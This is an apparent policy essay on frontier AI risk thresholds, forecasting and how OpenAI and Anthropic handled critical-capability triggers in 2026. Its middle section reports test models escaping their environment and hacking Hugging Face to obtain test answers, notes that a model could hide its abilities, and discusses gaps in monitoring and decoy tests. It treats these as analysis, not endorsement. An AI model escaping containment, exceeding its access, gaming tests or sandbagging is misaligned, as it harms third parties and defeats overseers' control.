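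The survey is more useful for deciding which risks to look at first than for choosing preparations, because the experts were not asked what any particular measure would achieve. They did think that practical efforts would cut the danger from competition between AI developers from about 17% to 7%, but would leave environmental harm at 12%. The survey did not specify those efforts, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

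### How well people have forecast AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament that collected such forecasts. Superforecasters and AI specialists both underestimated progress on tests of AI, and the superforecasters were further off.

Superforecasters and specialists both predicted when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025.

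Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities of catastrophe than specialists do. Their general forecasting record is a reason to trust them, but they predicted AI progress less accurately than the specialists, which makes it harder to decide whom to believe. If superforecasters expect dangerous AI abilities to arrive years later than they actually will, their five-year probabilities of catastrophe will be too low.

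The specialists' higher figures could still be wrong. The Olympiad forecasts were about what AI can do, and harm does not rise at a fixed rate as AI improves. Better AI also helps defenders, and governments may respond as the danger becomes obvious. A few tests of AI are limited evidence too, since unexpectedly fast progress alone could explain most of the errors. But both groups missed in the same direction, which suggests that planners should take the 81-fold case seriously.

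### Setting a limit on tolerable risk

Some industries have numerical limits for catastrophic failures. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once per billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of constant flight for a single aircraft.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider similar limits for AI. They define a risk threshold as the highest estimated risk that is acceptable, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Capability thresholds don't specify either number. A rule based on a risk threshold might prohibit a model from adding more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

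Murray and colleagues describe how a developer could apply such a limit to one scenario. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add $10bn a year to expected cybercrime losses. If one ransomware scenario accounts for a fiftieth of the total, its limit is $200m. If the model would add $500m without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 60% of the damage, and the developer can test whether they do. But if the true figure could be up to nine times higher or lower than $500m, the safeguards might need to prevent anywhere from 0% to 96% of the damage.

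There is a good case for making such limits binding. A capability threshold already implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but leaves it unstated. A stated number would let the public compare the risk from AI with the risks from aircraft and nuclear reactors, and would be harder for a company to reinterpret when it wanted to release a product. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that risk can rise gradually when developers keep changing what they compare their models with, and a limit on total risk would also catch this.

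Touzet and colleagues outline one approach, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the limits to policymakers, since how much danger to accept is not a technical question.

The argument against basing release decisions on these estimates is that they are too unreliable. A developer that wants to release a model can choose slightly more favourable but defensible values for several factors and bring the overall estimate below the threshold. In the four-factor example, reducing every factor by a third would cut the estimate by 80%. An auditor would struggle to prove any single value wrong.

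Experience will correct estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe only slowly. Airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year, so investigators can eventually tell if aircraft are failing too often. A regulator would need about 30,000 years without an AI catastrophe to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000, but developers replace their models within months.

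Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies could use the risk thresholds more directly. Relying mainly on capability thresholds seems right for now, because a developer can test whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work much more easily than it can test an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000.

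A regulator that still wanted a binding limit could apply it to the high estimate instead of the central one. Developers would then benefit from reducing their uncertainty as well as the danger. A developer whose estimate could be too low by a factor of nine would need a central estimate of 1 in 1,800 or lower to meet a 1-in-200 limit, which good safeguards might achieve. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and the estimate could be too low by a factor of 81, the central estimate would have to be 1 in 810,000 or lower. No developer could convincingly justify a number that small with present methods, so the limit would in practice ban the model.

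## What AI developers did when models reached their thresholds

By early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each passed some of their lower thresholds and added the required safeguards. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons, and found the burden reasonable. Later thresholds were supposed to require much more, possibly a halt. Both companies reached one of these later thresholds in the second half of 2026.

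### The promise to halt

Under its April 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

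Taken literally, the instruction allows OpenAI to end the halt just by writing down the Critical standard. Another passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the framework describes safeguards in detail only for the High level. OpenAI had put off writing the Critical standard because it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

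OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

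### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" when it disclosed its part on 21 July.

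Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later found that the models had also used a few accounts on other services, which it considered less serious. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

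OpenAI had been monitoring its main training runs and its staff's use of frontier models, which it judged to be its riskiest work, but not every test in which a model could use tools. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had in effect chosen which work was risky enough to monitor and wrongly left this test out. A hacking test needs monitoring more than most work does when the testers have turned off the usual safeguards.

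OpenAI had already warned of the general danger in its 2025 framework, saying that a model able to get past isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But in the same document, it gave safety drills a lower priority than continuous attempts to break its own defences. A drill that began after a model had escaped onto another company's network might have shown how long OpenAI would take to notice.

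After the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restored the work in stages. It also deactivated the prototype and paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, its next major model, which had played no part in the breach. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing.

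On 18 August OpenAI described its new monitoring system. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

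An hour is a great improvement on a week, but the target measures time only from detection, so it doesn't cover behaviour that the detectors miss.

OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run, which had been on hold, on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company released the model on 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and limited its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users.

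The evidence on safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%, chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Whether an attack succeeds also depends heavily on OpenAI's other layers of protection, including software that looks for misuse and stricter limits for risky accounts.

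OpenAI also built a test based on the breach, in which models faced very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking a decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that recognized the decoy would get the same perfect score. OpenAI had found in its own tests that Astra could hide its abilities without detection when pushed to do so.

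### Comparing the promise with the conduct

| The 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new security requirements, and continued the rest |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Extended monitoring to all use of Astra as an agent on 7 August, and announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient for release |
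| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, after it had stopped being able to rule out Critical ability |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* presented the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI has a reasonable case, because the halt exists to prevent development without safeguards and the company announced stricter controls as soon as it suspected that Astra was Critical. It acted on that suspicion for 25 days before announcing that Astra was Critical. It also held back its largest training run, though no law required it to.

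Still, OpenAI did not halt Astra's development in the ordinary sense. The two-week pause was a response to the breach, and some work on Astra continued after 7 August. OpenAI also restarted the large run, for future versions of Astra, before it told the public that Astra was Critical. Outsiders therefore could not question the finding or the safeguards before the run resumed.

A more serious complaint about July came from AI safety experts, who thought the models behind the breach might already have passed the Critical threshold (Fortune, 2026). The models had carried out a complex attack on a real company without anyone directing it, which resembles the framework's description of Critical. But that description also requires a well-defended target and a new strategy, and it is debatable whether the attack met either condition. OpenAI says it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and it calls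 Astra the first model it has designated as Critical. If the prototype was Critical too, the halt should have begun at least a few weeks earlier.

The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and interpreted the results. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the company's safeguards against misuse. There is also some doubt about who did the assessing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

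"Cannot rule out" worked well as a precautionary trigger for Astra because OpenAI could add monitoring and isolation without first proving that the danger was real. It did nothing about the prototype because it only protects people from models that somebody is already examining closely. A company that underestimates a model is unlikely to ask whether it can rule out the worst outcomes.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

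Anthropic changed its rules before reaching the hardest thresholds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would add stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain ability. Anthropic had also committed to pausing training if a model's abilities grew beyond what the company could control. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

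Anthropic (2026) reported that thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

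When Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, much as OpenAI did with Astra. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade anyone else.

The company also said that governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing competitiveness. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. The research organization RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and judged that it was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

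Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaced some of the firm commitments with two kinds of document:

- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding
- Risk Reports, published every three to six months, which describe the dangers, the safeguards and any gap between them and the industry-wide recommendations

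Outside experts must review the Risk Reports in some circumstances.

Defenders said the old policy had never been as firm as people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

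*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. According to the commentary, the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if somebody else has released one first. Some critics concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

Anthropic had reserved the right to change its policy, so the revision broke no formal rule. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because others can rely on it when pausing becomes difficult, so a promise the company can withdraw at that point is much less useful than it seemed.

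Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Some changes strengthened it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

The roadmap's goals have proved easy to postpone. On 5 May, Anthropic (2026) moved a deadline for ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September. It explained that the same staff and money would improve safety more if spent on another goal. That may well be true, and the delay shows that a nonbinding deadline does little to constrain a company that sees a better use for its resources.

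In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed some safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, according to Anthropic (2026). The delay was trivial and the reason was sensible, but Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

### A threshold reached by forecast

The threshold for automated AI research had troubled Anthropic for some time. On 10 February, two weeks before it published version 3.0 of its policy, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Under the current version, an expected doubling in the speed of AI progress can be enough to cross the threshold.

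Anthropic said in an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Acting on a forecast has an advantage when progress is fast, because a company that waits for proof may get it after the danger has arrived. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so meeting the threshold did not oblige it to stop training.

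METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had published its own estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data that Anthropic shared, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

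METR's estimate closely resembles the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but it covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole. The estimate suggests that Anthropic was closer to the threshold than its filing implied, but does not prove that the company had reached it on observed progress.

METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that outside reviewers are useful, because a company's own report can be too reassuring even when its policy promises openness. But readers cannot fully check METR's work either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a real danger if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's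 judgement instead of Anthropic's.

### What it costs to stop alone

Anthropic's main argument against pausing alone is that less careful developers would continue and take the lead. The company warns in its policy that this "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument is plausible but also convenient, because every developer can make it about the others.

Suppose two developers are each considering a month's pause. A developer that pauses alone loses $300m of business to its rival. If both pause, each loses $50m from delayed sales. Each developer that continues adds $100m to both developers' expected losses from a disaster. These invented figures give the following results for one developer.

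| | Rival continues | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | Loses $200m | Gains $200m |
| Developer pauses | Loses $400m | Loses $50m |

The developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and lose $200m each, although they would have lost only $50m each if both had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out harm to everyone else. Counting that harm would strengthen the case for a joint pause without changing either company's incentives.

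OpenAI's conduct shows that a developer can pause despite competition. It paused with no agreement in place and says this hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the main pause lasted two weeks, and nobody knows whether the company would have accepted a six-month pause. Anthropic, which had called in June for a way to coordinate a global pause, did not join OpenAI's. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would need no pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

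Many people inside these companies want somebody else to set the rules. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki called for voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Mink noted that Pachocki's essay gave no numerical trigger for a pause and didn't say how long one should last. OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits also didn't specify an exact threshold.

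OpenAI is still revising its rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The requirement would apply earlier than the current framework usually does, and would not depend on a model crossing a threshold. But OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those nuclear and aviation companies prepare, as an aspiration.

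Revising a rule in light of experience is often right. Britain, for example, kept its 2011 influenza strategy for nine years and then had the wrong plan for Covid-19. But a company gives up almost nothing by promising to halt while a disaster seems remote. When a model reaches the threshold, the company knows much more about the danger, and it also knows exactly how much money and time it would lose by halting. If it rewrites the rule then, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so because of what it learned about the danger or to avoid those losses.

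### What an insurer's supervisor can do

An insurer's managers would face similar temptations if they could choose how much capital to hold. The law takes most of that choice away.

| | Insurer | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Legislators and regulators | The developer, for its own framework |
| What the standard measures | Capital, in money | Abilities, described in words |
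| Who checks | A supervisor, which must approve any capital model the insurer builds | The developer, with reviewers it usually chooses |
| What follows a breach | A recovery plan with a deadline, then possible loss of the licence | Mostly what the developer decides |
| Who can change the standard | Legislators and regulators | The developer |

Under the European rules, an insurer that falls below its capital requirement normally has two months to submit a recovery plan and six months to restore its capital. It can argue that the requirement is too strict, but even if it is right, it must meet the requirement until somebody else changes it. Its competitors have to meet the same standard, so holding enough capital does not put it at a disadvantage.

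California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1m for each failure to follow the safety framework that state law requires it to publish. That is a small sum for a company that has reportedly bought up to $300m of insurance for AI risks. It is also unclear whether the law covers the promise to halt, because OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond its legal duties.

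Anthropic's statement in November has more legal weight because the company made it in a securities filing. Investors can sue if a filing is misleading, so Anthropic had good reason to be accurate about having met the threshold. But securities law protects investors and does not require the company to make its models safe.

A regulator with the power to enforce the existing frameworks would also need definitions that its own inspectors could test, access to unreleased models, and the authority to stop a training run while it investigated. Two accountants measuring an insurer's capital should get roughly the same answer, but two experts could examine the Hugging Face breach and honestly disagree about whether the models had used a "novel" strategy against a "hardened" target. The regulator could also decide how long a pause lasts, so the developer would not have to judge its own safeguards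 while its rivals catch up.
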